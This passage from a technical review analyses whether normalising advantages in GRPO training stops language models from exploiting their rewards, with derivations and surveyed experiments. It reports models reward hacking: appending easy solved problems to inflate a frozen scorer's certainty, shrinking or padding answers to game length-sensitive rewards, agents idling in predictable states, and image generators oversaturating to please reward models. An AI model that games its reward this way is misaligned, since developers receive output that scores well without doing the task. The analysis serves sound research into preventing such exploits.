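$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

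In a large group, the mean score is close to $c+pd$. The mean-only advantage is therefore $(1-p)d$ for an exploit and $-pd$ for an honest answer. Raising $z$ slightly changes the log-probability of an exploit at the rate $1-p$ and that of an honest answer at the rate $-p$. The expected gradient multiplies each advantage by the matching rate and averages over the two behaviours:

$$p\,(1-p)d\,(1-p)+(1-p)(-pd)(-p)=d\,p(1-p).$$

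The standard deviation of the scores is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it turns the advantages into z-scores and gives a gradient of

$$\frac{d\,p(1-p)}{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Normalisation cancels the size of the margin by which an exploit outscores the other responses, so training reinforces an exploit that scores slightly higher as strongly as one that scores far higher. The table gives the gradients for an exploit that the policy uses 1% of the time.

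| Exploit's lead $d$ | Gradient with mean-only advantages | Gradient with z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0995 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0995 |
| 4,000 | 39.6 | 0.0995 |

For a lead of 4,000, z-scores weaken the push by a factor of about 400, which is the case the defence is meant for. For a lead of 0.05, they strengthen it by a factor of about 200. They leave it unchanged when the lead $d$ equals $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 here and falls to a minimum of 2 when the policy exploits half the time. Many of the exploits described earlier had a lead of at most 1, because the maximum score was 1, so z-scores strengthen the push towards all of them.

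Optimisers such as Adam cancel part of this difference when every prompt in the batch has scores on the same scale, because they rescale the gradient before applying it. The difference matters most when the scale varies between prompts. Normalisation then gives a prompt on which the exploit leads by 0.05 as much influence as one on which a correct answer leads by 1, provided that the two behaviours are equally common.

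Small groups weaken the average gradient towards a rare exploit. At $p=0.01$, a group of eight has a $0.99^8$, or about 92%, chance of containing no exploit. Such a group gives no signal, so it doesn't make the exploit less likely either. The exact formula of Bay and Yearick, averaged over all groups of eight, gives a gradient of 0.026 with z-scores. This is about a quarter of the large-group value, but still about 60 times the mean-only gradient of 0.00043. If 100 prompts in a batch are open to the same exploit, about eight of their groups will contain it, and each of these will push the policy towards it.

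With both kinds of advantage, the gradient is positive whenever $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the logit keeps rising and $p$ approaches 1, but at different speeds. With large groups, a step size of 0.1 and a lead of 0.05, the exploit grows from 1% to 50% of responses in about 200 updates with z-scores and about 21,600 with mean-only advantages.

### The arcsine objective

The two gradients belong to two different objectives. The mean-only gradient increases $dp$, the average extra score from exploiting. The z-score gradient increases $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, because

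$$\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dz}\,2\arcsin\sqrt p=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\times p(1-p)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The first factor is the slope of the arcsine function with respect to $p$, and the second is the rate at which $p$ changes with the logit. As the policy moves from never exploiting to always exploiting, the mean-only objective rises from 0 to $d$, while the arcsine objective rises from 0 to $\pi$ no matter how small the lead is.

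Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derived this objective for scores of 0 and 1. They showed that several training methods each maximise an increasing function of $p$, the probability that the scorer accepts a response. The function is $p$ itself for training on the raw scores, approximately $\arcsin\sqrt p$ for GRPO, and close to $\log p$ for rejection sampling, which trains only on accepted responses. All these functions are highest at $p=1$, so if the model is flexible enough to reach the maximum on every prompt, each method ends with all the probability on accepted responses. In their setting the accepted responses are the correct ones, but the mathematics is the same if the scorer accepts an exploit.

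When prompts compete for a model's limited capacity, or when training stops early, the choice of function still determines which prompts improve first. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same arcsine objective and adds the condition that every update uses fresh responses from the current policy. With several updates per batch, GRPO follows this objective only approximately.

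Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether the sign of the lead matters in a real language model. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the pass-or-fail rewards. The key quantity in their theory is the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. If 70% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones pass, the difference is 0.3. Accuracy on held-out problems improved during training when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative. In their mathematical model, the size of the difference changes the speed of training but not the outcome.

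Every reward in that experiment was 0 or 1 and every group had normalised advantages, so neither bounded scores nor z-scores prevented the decline. But the corruption was random, whereas a real exploit is a particular kind of response that a policy first has to find. Rad and colleagues note that in their model, a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, because training can only reinforce what the policy already samples. Normalisation does not affect whether the policy first samples an exploit.

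### Bounded updates and unbounded drift

Normalisation does limit how much a single update can change the policy. In the two-behaviour case, the z-score gradient is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1, no update can move the logit by more than 0.05. Going from 1% exploitation to 99% requires moving the logit by 9.2, which takes at least 184 updates, or about 390 when following the gradient. Normalisation therefore limits how fast the policy can change, but a long enough run can still move it any distance. Tian and colleagues likewise say that their guarantees cover only the initial direction of an update from the policy that generated the responses.

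Limiting the raw scores does not limit how far training moves the policy either. Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, using mean-only advantages, groups of two and no KL penalty. After 500 steps the model put all its probability on the best option, even though the scores never left the range from 0 to 1.

Ratio clipping, GRPO's other limit on updates, does not prevent drift either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that clipping changes the objective without forcing the probability ratios to stay inside the clipping interval. A token outside the interval may stop contributing to the update, but updates driven by other tokens can still change its probability. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, Gao and colleagues also found that clipping barely changed the final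 policies, which stayed close to those their theory predicts without it. Stopping a policy partway requires a force that grows as the policy moves. A KL penalty can provide such a force, but DACE did not have one.

The limit on advantages can also weaken attempts to correct an exploit. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines a programming task in which a basic checker scores every response and a better, more resource-intensive checker audits a few. In one group of eight, four responses are hacks that pass the basic checker and four are genuine attempts that fail. Without audits, z-scores (computed here with the sample standard deviation) give each hack an advantage of about 0.94, so training on the group makes the policy more likely to hack.

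When audits are rare, normalisation limits the effect of multiplying the penalty for each caught hack to make up for those missed. However large the penalty, the caught hack's advantage cannot fall below −2.47, and each of the other seven responses gets about 0.35, including the three hacks that escaped. The paper measures the net push towards hacking by adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the group size. This gives 0.468 with no audits, −0.468 if the better checker audits every response, and 0.016 with rare audits and enlarged penalties. The enlarged penalty therefore cancels most of the push but does not reverse it on average. The paper proposes enlarging the correction after normalisation, where the limit no longer applies.

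### The protection that remains

Normalisation does protect training against changes that affect a whole group alike, and subtracting the mean is enough for this. If a reward model starts adding two points to every response's score, the advantages stay the same. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this when training a planner, a model whose written reasoning guides a second model called the executor. Part of the planner's reward depends on how well the executor does without any plan. This part is the same for every plan written for a given problem, so it cancels, and the planner isn't rewarded for being given an easy problem.

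Dividing by the standard deviation protects against a change of scale. As a policy changes, a reward model may begin to spread its scores more widely. With only the mean subtracted, updates then grow in proportion, which can make training unstable, while z-scores stay the same. The division also stops a prompt with scores from 0 to 100 from overwhelming one with scores from 0 to 1 just because of its units. This makes training steadier, but the policy can still learn to exploit the reward model.

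Units also matter when a reward has several parts, because normalisation can then change which response has the highest total. In DACE, min-max normalisation keeps certainty from outweighing correctness, which is probably its most useful effect there, but this depends on a correctness reward to rank the responses. When all 16 responses are correct or all are wrong, only certainty distinguishes them, and GRPO's z-score cancels the 0.05 weight on certainty, as Wang showed for side rewards in general.

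## Training a model on its own confidence

In DACE, a correctness reward kept the certainty reward in check. Several research groups have instead trained models on an intrinsic reward alone, using group-relative advantages. If normalisation removes the incentive to exploit a score, these runs should stay stable. Some stayed stable until they ended, but many collapsed, including runs that definitely used z-scores.

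### Self-certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a training method whose only reward is self-certainty. At each position $t$ in a response $o$, the model assigns a probability $p_t(j)$ to every token $j$ in its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution $U$ and this distribution, averaged over the response:

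$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(j)\bigr).$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 0 if each token has probability 0.25. It is 0.43 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 for 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. But it rises to 2.46 for 0.7, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001, even though the model has divided its probability mainly between two tokens. The formula gives every token equal weight, so the result depends mostly on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. These properties make it the kind of score that normalising within groups is meant for.

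Intuitor replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty, and its published formula uses z-scores. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven responses per problem and a small KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO using the true answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model trained with GRPO scored 8.5%.

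The run lasted only 58 updates, and the mathematics gains came early. After 10 updates the model scored 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 61.2% and 79.2% at the end. The training may also have harmed the model's other abilities. When Wen and colleagues repeated it with the same model and problems, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 36.9% to 24.5%. Zhao and colleagues had measured no such loss.

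### A frozen scorer and an updating scorer

In Intuitor, the policy computes the certainty of its own responses, so the scorer changes with every update. To see whether this matters, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a run scored by a frozen copy of the original model. Around the 100th update, the policy in that run learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen model was very certain about that easy text, which raised the average certainty for the whole response. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. A policy in *ScalePRM* had exploited its reward model in almost the same way.

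The frozen-scorer run is a direct counterexample to the defence, because the policy hacked an intrinsic reward even though z-scores limited every advantage. The run with the updating scorer stayed stable, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the reward changing along with the policy. This is plausible, because a frozen scorer gives the appended problem the same high value however often the policy uses it. Both runs used the same group-relative normalisation, so it does not explain why only one stayed stable.

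Updating the scorer during training does not guarantee stability either. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the assigned problem and then start on an unrelated one. When Zhao and colleagues trained it with their original settings, this tendency grew stronger and the model's behaviour collapsed at the very start of training. They got stable runs by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. Lowering the learning rate from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$ could by itself stop the 7B model's performance from falling after a short climb.

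### Does relative weighting prevent hacking?

One of Zhao and colleagues' ablations seems to support the defence. They made self-certainty the training objective and optimised it directly, instead of using it to weight responses as Intuitor does. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while Intuitor remained stable. They conclude that Intuitor mitigates reward hacking because it uses self-certainty "only as a relative weighting factor".

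The two methods differ in more than normalisation, however. Write $u_\theta(o)$ for the self-certainty of a response. The average self-certainty changes with the parameters in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u_\theta(o)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_\theta(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta u_\theta(o)\bigr].$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more frequent, and the second makes the model more certain about the text it has written, whether or not that text is correct. GRPO uses only the first term because it treats each score as a fixed number. Optimising self-certainty directly, with a loss on the sampled text, uses the second. If all seven responses to a problem have the same self-certainty, they give GRPO no training signal, but direct optimisation still raises the model's certainty about all seven.

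Any policy-gradient method drops the second term, even one that uses raw scores. The ablation therefore shows that using certainty as a weight is safer than optimising it directly, but not that dividing by the standard deviation, or even subtracting the mean, made Intuitor stable. Testing that would require a comparison run that keeps the policy gradient and changes only the advantage.

Zhao and colleagues' other experiments also count against their explanation. They kept GRPO and replaced self-certainty with four different rewards, and all four runs went badly:

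| Reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy of the next-token distribution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | After a few updates, the same character in reply to every prompt |
| Total log-probability of the response | Qwen2.5-3B | Length and accuracy fell sharply |
| Average log-probability per token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Overly long responses and falling accuracy |
| 0 or 1 at random | Qwen2.5-3B | Severe loss of performance |

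All of these rewards were relative weights too, but the two log-probability runs show why that wasn't enough. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a total log-probability of −10.5 and one of 1,000 tokens has −105. The z-score shrinks the gap, but the short response still gets the higher advantage, whatever its quality. Averaging per token removes this bias but introduces another, because a long response can raise its average with many easily predicted tokens. The random reward favours no response on average, so its run must have deteriorated for a different reason, probably the accumulated noise of updates that normalisation keeps at full size.

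Wen and colleagues found the same kind of length bias in a reward that favours responses with small gradients. Gradients tend to cancel over a long text, so their average size fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to about 90 for responses of 1,000 tokens. The policy could therefore raise its reward just by writing more. Multiplying the average by the square root of the length made the two values nearly equal, at about 2,850 and 2,840. Without this correction, responses became far longer and accuracy collapsed. If that run kept their ranking and z-scores, two layers of normalisation failed to stop the exploit. The length correction stopped it by correcting the order of the scores.

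### Five rewards that rise and then fall

Intuitor's main runs ended after 50 to 117 updates, so they don't show what happens with longer training. A study by He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, testing five intrinsic rewards separately. One was majority voting, which gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common in its group and 0 otherwise. At first, this worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell while the reward kept rising.

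The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The most common answer in the group | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
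| Token-level entropy | Next-token distributions with low entropy | Repetition |

The last three rows match Zhao and colleagues' results. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so it favours short answers, whereas an average improves when the policy pads its answer with predictable text.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Nearly every setting ended in decline, although the timing differed. With majority voting, runs with groups of 32 collapsed within 180 updates and runs with groups of 16 within 220, while those with groups of eight or fewer lasted for the whole pass through the data. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes. In a deliberately extreme run, they collected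 one set of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from it. The majority reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero.

He and colleagues report computing advantages with GRPO but do not say whether they divided by the standard deviation. GRPO normally includes this step, so the rewards were probably z-scored, but these runs are weaker evidence on this point than those of Zhao and colleagues. Self-certainty was also the most robust of the certainty rewards. It was largely insensitive to group size and did not collapse within one pass, though it brought little improvement.

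### Why an intrinsic reward sharpens what the model already prefers

He and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about majority voting. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses give the majority answer. In each round, training raises the reward but pays a KL cost, with coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the policy at the start of that round. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1. The reward $r$ is 1 for majority responses and 0 for the rest, so the odds of giving the majority answer grow by a constant factor:

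$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates achieve only part of this increase in each round, but the theorem shows that $p$ still converges to 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress. The policy ends up always giving the answer it preferred at the start for each problem, and the reward never depends on whether that answer is correct.

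The theorem uses raw rewards, and z-scores would only speed up the process. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation widens the reward gap between majority and minority responses from 1 to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never less than 2. The odds then grow by a factor of at least $e^{2/\beta}$ in each round.

To check the prediction, He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per update. The four majority answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, kept their lead throughout, and all had more than 98% after 50 updates.

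The proof covers only majority voting. He et al. sketch a similar argument for the probability and entropy rewards, which are higher for more probable responses. They note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a response can score highly without being probable. In the four-token example, the distribution with the highest self-certainty gave its top token a probability of only 70%.

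Another experiment again trained the model on one problem at a time, using 25 mathematics problems and a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. After 100 passes, the model's top answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already had. The experiment used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, so it illustrates sharpening but does not test z-scores.

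Sharpening can still raise accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, training it to give its most common answer more often makes it right more often. This explains the early gains and why they stop once the model gives its most common answer every time.

### The same collapse in code

Majority voting is difficult to apply to programs because two correct solutions can look quite different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four certainty rewards, including self-certainty, on 6,753 programming problems. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sampled 16 responses per problem and applied no KL penalty. In earlier work, He and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with majority voting, and the votes remained reliable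 throughout.

With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 15.2% around update 50 and fell to 9.3% by update 200. GRPO with real test cases reached 15.4% at update 100 and did not collapse. Under all four certainty rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by update 100. Words that mark step-by-step reasoning became rarer, and repetition increased. Jin and colleagues also saw responses shorten in larger models, up to seven billion parameters.

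They also examined why the signal stopped working. By update 105, self-certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, so it distinguished them less well than in the model trained with test cases. On mathematics, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues had found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers best in the model trained with Intuitor. The shorter training may explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differed. Normalising within each group cancels the shared rise, so the harm comes from the shrinking gap in self-certainty between right and wrong programs.

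Sampling more responses per problem did not improve the results of training on self-certainty in this study. Groups of eight and 12 finished at 14.6% and 14.2%, compared with 9.3% for groups of 16. The comparison is uneven, because the smaller groups trained for only 80 and 70 updates, and the largest for 200. Still, self-certainty rose fastest with 16 responses, which suggests that the larger group sped up the exploitation. In mathematics, however, Zhao and colleagues had found that doubling the group from seven to 14 raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 61.2% to 64.4%. Larger groups give less noisy advantages, so they help while certainty still tracks correctness and speed up the decline once it stops doing so.

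Some of the damage remained after the intrinsic reward was replaced. When Jin and colleagues switched to GRPO with test cases after 50 updates on self-certainty, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as without the self-certainty training. When they switched after 105 updates, it reached only 12.0% within the 40 further updates they ran. By then the model's responses varied so little that there were few differences for even a correct reward to reinforce.

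### Why small training sets often escape

He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems prevented collapse under majority voting. They trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. In a variant with 32 problems, the model improved on other test problems even though almost all the initial majority answers were wrong.

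Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 updates on 32 problems, the policy's KL divergence from the original model was just 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. The rewards also run out sooner, because a problem stops contributing to training once all eight responses to it agree.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more precise account, in which collapse spreads between problems through the parameters they share. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The logit $z_i$ that determines the choice on problem $i$ is the sum of a parameter for that problem alone and a shared parameter with strength $\lambda$. With step size $\eta$, the average change in the logit is

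$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle.$$

Here $F$ is the push from majority voting on one problem, and $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all problems. With three responses per problem and raw rewards, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of answering +. It is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is.

The first term makes the model more confident in its preferred answer to each problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because training visits each problem less often. The second term pushes the model towards the same answer on every problem, and it doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. If the model prefers + on half the problems and − on the other half, the second term starts at zero, but random sampling soon tips it slightly one way. This shared push then grows while the model is undecided, meaning that its preferred answer to each problem has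 a probability below about 79%. With few problems, the model settles on an answer to each one before the shared push becomes strong. With many problems, the push has time to flip the minority, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

The number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\star/F(a)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, $a$ is the logit of the preferred answer at the start and $F^\star$ is the push at the edge of the undecided range. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial preference of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Its closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, because $\lambda$ was a free choice.

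Ding then tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which had to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version built so that no parameter could push all the answers the same way never collapsed. Adding a shared parameter back restored the collapse. Forecasts of which runs would collapse, based on the initial network, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse.

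Both accounts suggest that test-time training, in which a model trains on the problems it must answer, should be fairly safe because its problem sets are usually small. When He and colleagues trained with majority voting on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a second set. But when Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench, accuracy still declined, though more slowly, and with self-certainty it fell from 16% to 10%. Their set was larger, and the kind of reward probably mattered too. Majority voting stops producing updates once all the responses agree, whereas self-certainty still gives different scores to responses with the same answer.

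### Switching normalisation on and off

Ding also compares the simplified model trained on raw rewards with the same model trained on GRPO's z-scores, a test missing from Zhao and colleagues' ablation. With three responses per problem, both versions had the same threshold for collapse.

In groups of three, once the algorithm subtracts the mean, only groups that split two to one have any effect. Their standard deviation is always 0.47, so dividing by it multiplies every nonzero advantage by 2.12. Compared with raw rewards, the average update is two-thirds as large with the mean-only advantage and 1.41 times as large with z-scores. These factors scale the individual and the shared changes equally, so they alter how soon the model collapses but not whether it does. In larger groups, the standard deviation varies with the split and the three methods are no longer exactly proportional, but Ding's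 simulations still show a threshold.

Votes of 0 and 1 cannot produce the extreme raw scores that normalisation is supposed to limit, so this result does not settle how z-scores affect training on self-certainty. Testing this would require training a language model on self-certainty in two runs that differ only in whether they use z-scores or the mean-only advantage, both long enough for a decline to appear.

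## How small score differences become full-size updates

Researchers have trained language models on other kinds of reward in pairs of runs that differ only in whether the algorithm divides by the within-group spread. In several pairs, the run with the division did much worse. Nearly equal scores caused the damage, whereas the proposed defence targets extreme ones.

The fixed sum of squared z-scores limits the advantage of an extreme score, but it also produces a full-size update even when the responses hardly differ. If seven responses score 0.500 and the eighth scores 0.501, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among seven wrong ones. The 0.001 difference may be noise in the scorer, or may come from a side reward that the developer wanted to keep minor.

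### Why a smaller coefficient does not help

Developers often add a side reward for something like brevity or format, and multiply it by a small coefficient $\lambda$ so that it cannot outweigh the task. Write $s_i$ for the side reward of response $i$. In an all-fail group, every response has the same task reward $C$, so the total is $C+\lambda s_i$. The group's mean is $C+\lambda\bar s$ and its standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the side reward. The advantage is therefore

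$$\hat A_i=\frac{(C+\lambda s_i)-(C+\lambda\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ has cancelled, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't change the advantages in this group. It also cancels when every response succeeds, because $C$ is again the same for all of them. Mean-only advantages in these groups are $\lambda(s_i-\bar s)$, so reducing $\lambda$ shrinks them proportionally, as intended.

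When a group contains both successes and failures, the coefficient still limits the side reward's influence. With one success in a group of eight, a side reward between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.33. After normalisation, the side reward can therefore separate two responses by at most about 0.15, while the success leads the failures by about 3.

The cancellation has two limits. The small constant in the denominator can weaken the side reward, but usually only when the coefficient is as low as a few millionths. If a second side reward also varies within the group, the coefficient still determines their relative weight, although together they produce a full-size update.

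DACE should have this problem whenever a group of 16 responses is all wrong or all right, because the rewards then differ only in the certainty term, which has a weight of 0.05. After min-max scaling, certainty in such a group has a standard deviation between 0.18 and 0.5, so the most and least certain responses, whose rewards differ by only 0.05, get advantages that differ by between 2 and 5.7. For comparison, the advantages of a right and a wrong answer in an evenly split group differ by about 2. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, 44% of groups are all wrong, and in those groups certainty alone would produce a full-size update. This is an inference from the formulas, and it assumes that DACE uses GRPO's usual division and keeps these groups in the batch.

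### A prediction reward that ruined household agents

Wang tested the cancellation in 74 preregistered training runs, most of them on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At every step, it also had to predict features of its next observation, such as the location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The side reward was $\lambda$ times the change in this score since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the side reward could total at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

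With z-scores, this small reward made the policy collapse. The 4B model's success rate first rose to 34%, then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, the model predicted its observations perfectly, but it used all 50 steps of every episode and completed no tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem: if living things try to minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark room and stay there?

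When every attempt in a group failed, only the prediction reward differed between attempts, so the updates favoured familiar, predictable situations. The policy then succeeded even less often, which produced more all-fail groups. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from a little over half to 100%.

Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to final success rates of 1% or less. The typical size of the inflated advantages was between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend as the coefficient increased tenfold. The 1.7B and 8B models also collapsed, reaching zero success at steps 30 and 65 respectively. Wang had predicted that the largest model would last longest, but the 4B model did.

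The runs below used the 4B model with the same training budget. Success is the average over the last six checks during training.

| Side reward | Advantage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Z-score | 49.5% |
| Prediction | Z-score | 1.0% |
| Prediction | Mean-only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean-only | 52.6% |
| Prediction | Z-score, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random, with the same spread | Z-score | 23.4% |

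The second and third rows differ only in the division, and removing it brought the agent back to the level of ordinary training. The prediction reward itself did not help, since the mean-only run without it did equally well. When Wang retested the final models on 140 games, the mean-only run with the prediction reward scored 52.9%, the collapsed run 0.7% and the ordinary run 42.9%.

With a random side reward, which the policy could not influence, amplified noise cut success by 26 points, but the policy did not settle into a fixed behaviour as it had with the prediction reward. Noise alone can therefore waste much of a training run, but complete collapse also required a reward that the policy could learn to raise.

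Amplification did not always cause such damage. Every run also penalised invalid actions by 0.1, and the division inflated this penalty in the same way, yet ordinary training stayed healthy. A side reward for stated confidence did not cause a collapse either, because the agent soon reported high confidence every time, so there were no differences in that reward to inflate. The size of a side reward therefore matters less than how long it keeps varying within groups.

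Removing the division prevented collapse but did not reverse it. When Wang switched a collapsed policy to mean-only advantages, the advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but success stayed at zero for the next 11 checks. By then, the policy succeeded too rarely for the task reward to reinforce success.

The failure also appeared on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Ordinary training reached 60.4%, while training with the prediction reward reached 1.0% with z-scores and 59.4% with mean-only advantages. WebShop gives continuous task scores, so its groups are rarely tied exactly. The failure can occur without exact ties if the prediction reward supplies most of the spread in a group's scores. Wang repeated the main collapse with a second random seed, but the mean-only runs with the prediction reward are single runs, and all the models come from the Qwen3 family.

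### A length penalty that erased the answers

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same mechanism on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty that rose to 0.3 at 512 characters, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest scored highest. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom" because they don't reflect any difference in correctness.

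A typical all-fail group in this setting has scores from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Its z-scores run from about −1.4 to 1.4, as large as those of a mixed group with real successes and failures. Subtracting only the mean gives the all-fail group advantages from about −0.12 to 0.12, while the mixed group's reach about 0.7 in either direction, about six times as large.

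Yu trained Qwen2.5 models for 40 steps with five responses per problem. In some runs, the algorithm ignored every group whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

| Task and model size | Z-score | Z-score, filtered by outcome | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 8.0% | 75.4% | 71.8% |
| MATH, 7B | 0.0% | 64.7% | 67.5% |

The model started at about 71.5% on GSM8K. In the failed runs, responses shrank to a few tokens, too short to contain any working. Lowering the maximum penalty to 0.1 left accuracy at 5.5%. Raising it to 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero, and responses averaged a single token.

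The first two GSM8K figures are averages over four runs, and the failed runs ranged from 0% to 24.7%. Every other figure in the table comes from a single run. The mean-only result is more convincing than a single run would be, because it appeared for two model sizes on two tasks.

Two other side rewards caused no collapse. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored highest, the model ended at 73.6% with z-scores and no filter. When wrong answers lost points for lacking the expected answer marker, it ended at 74.5%. Yu suggests that extreme shortening removes the solution itself, which padding or formatting leaves intact. Each result comes from a single run of 40 steps, so these rewards might still cause damage over longer training.

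Yu's account focuses on groups where every response failed, but correct responses also lost points for length. In a group where every response was correct, the division would also have turned slight differences in length into full-size advantages for the shortest response. Such groups must have been common, since the starting accuracy was 71.5%. Filtering by outcome removes both kinds of group, so the experiments do not show how much each contributed.

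### Clustered scores from reward models and judges

Reward models produce close scores even without a side reward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained an image generator with groups of eight images per prompt. Their reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the small spread turned the slight differences between scores into large advantages. They call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. With the reward model HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its run failed earlier, which fits their explanation.

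These are clear cases of reward hacking under z-scores, but the proposed remedy does not show whether dividing by the standard deviation caused them. Wang and colleagues had a model compare every pair of images, used each image's share of wins as its reward and then computed z-scores as before. If the comparisons are consistent, the win rates of eight images are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, even when the images are almost identical. A trivial difference therefore still leads to a full-size update. The larger spread of win rates cannot be the reason the remedy helps, because the z-score cancels it.

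Another run still used UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, which amounts to ranking them. The darkening was much weaker, and the score on a test of prompt-following rose from 63.6 to 64.3. The sum of squared advantages was unchanged, so the benefit probably came from spacing the advantages evenly within each group. A run that subtracted the mean from the original scores without dividing by the standard deviation would have tested the illusory-advantage explanation directly.

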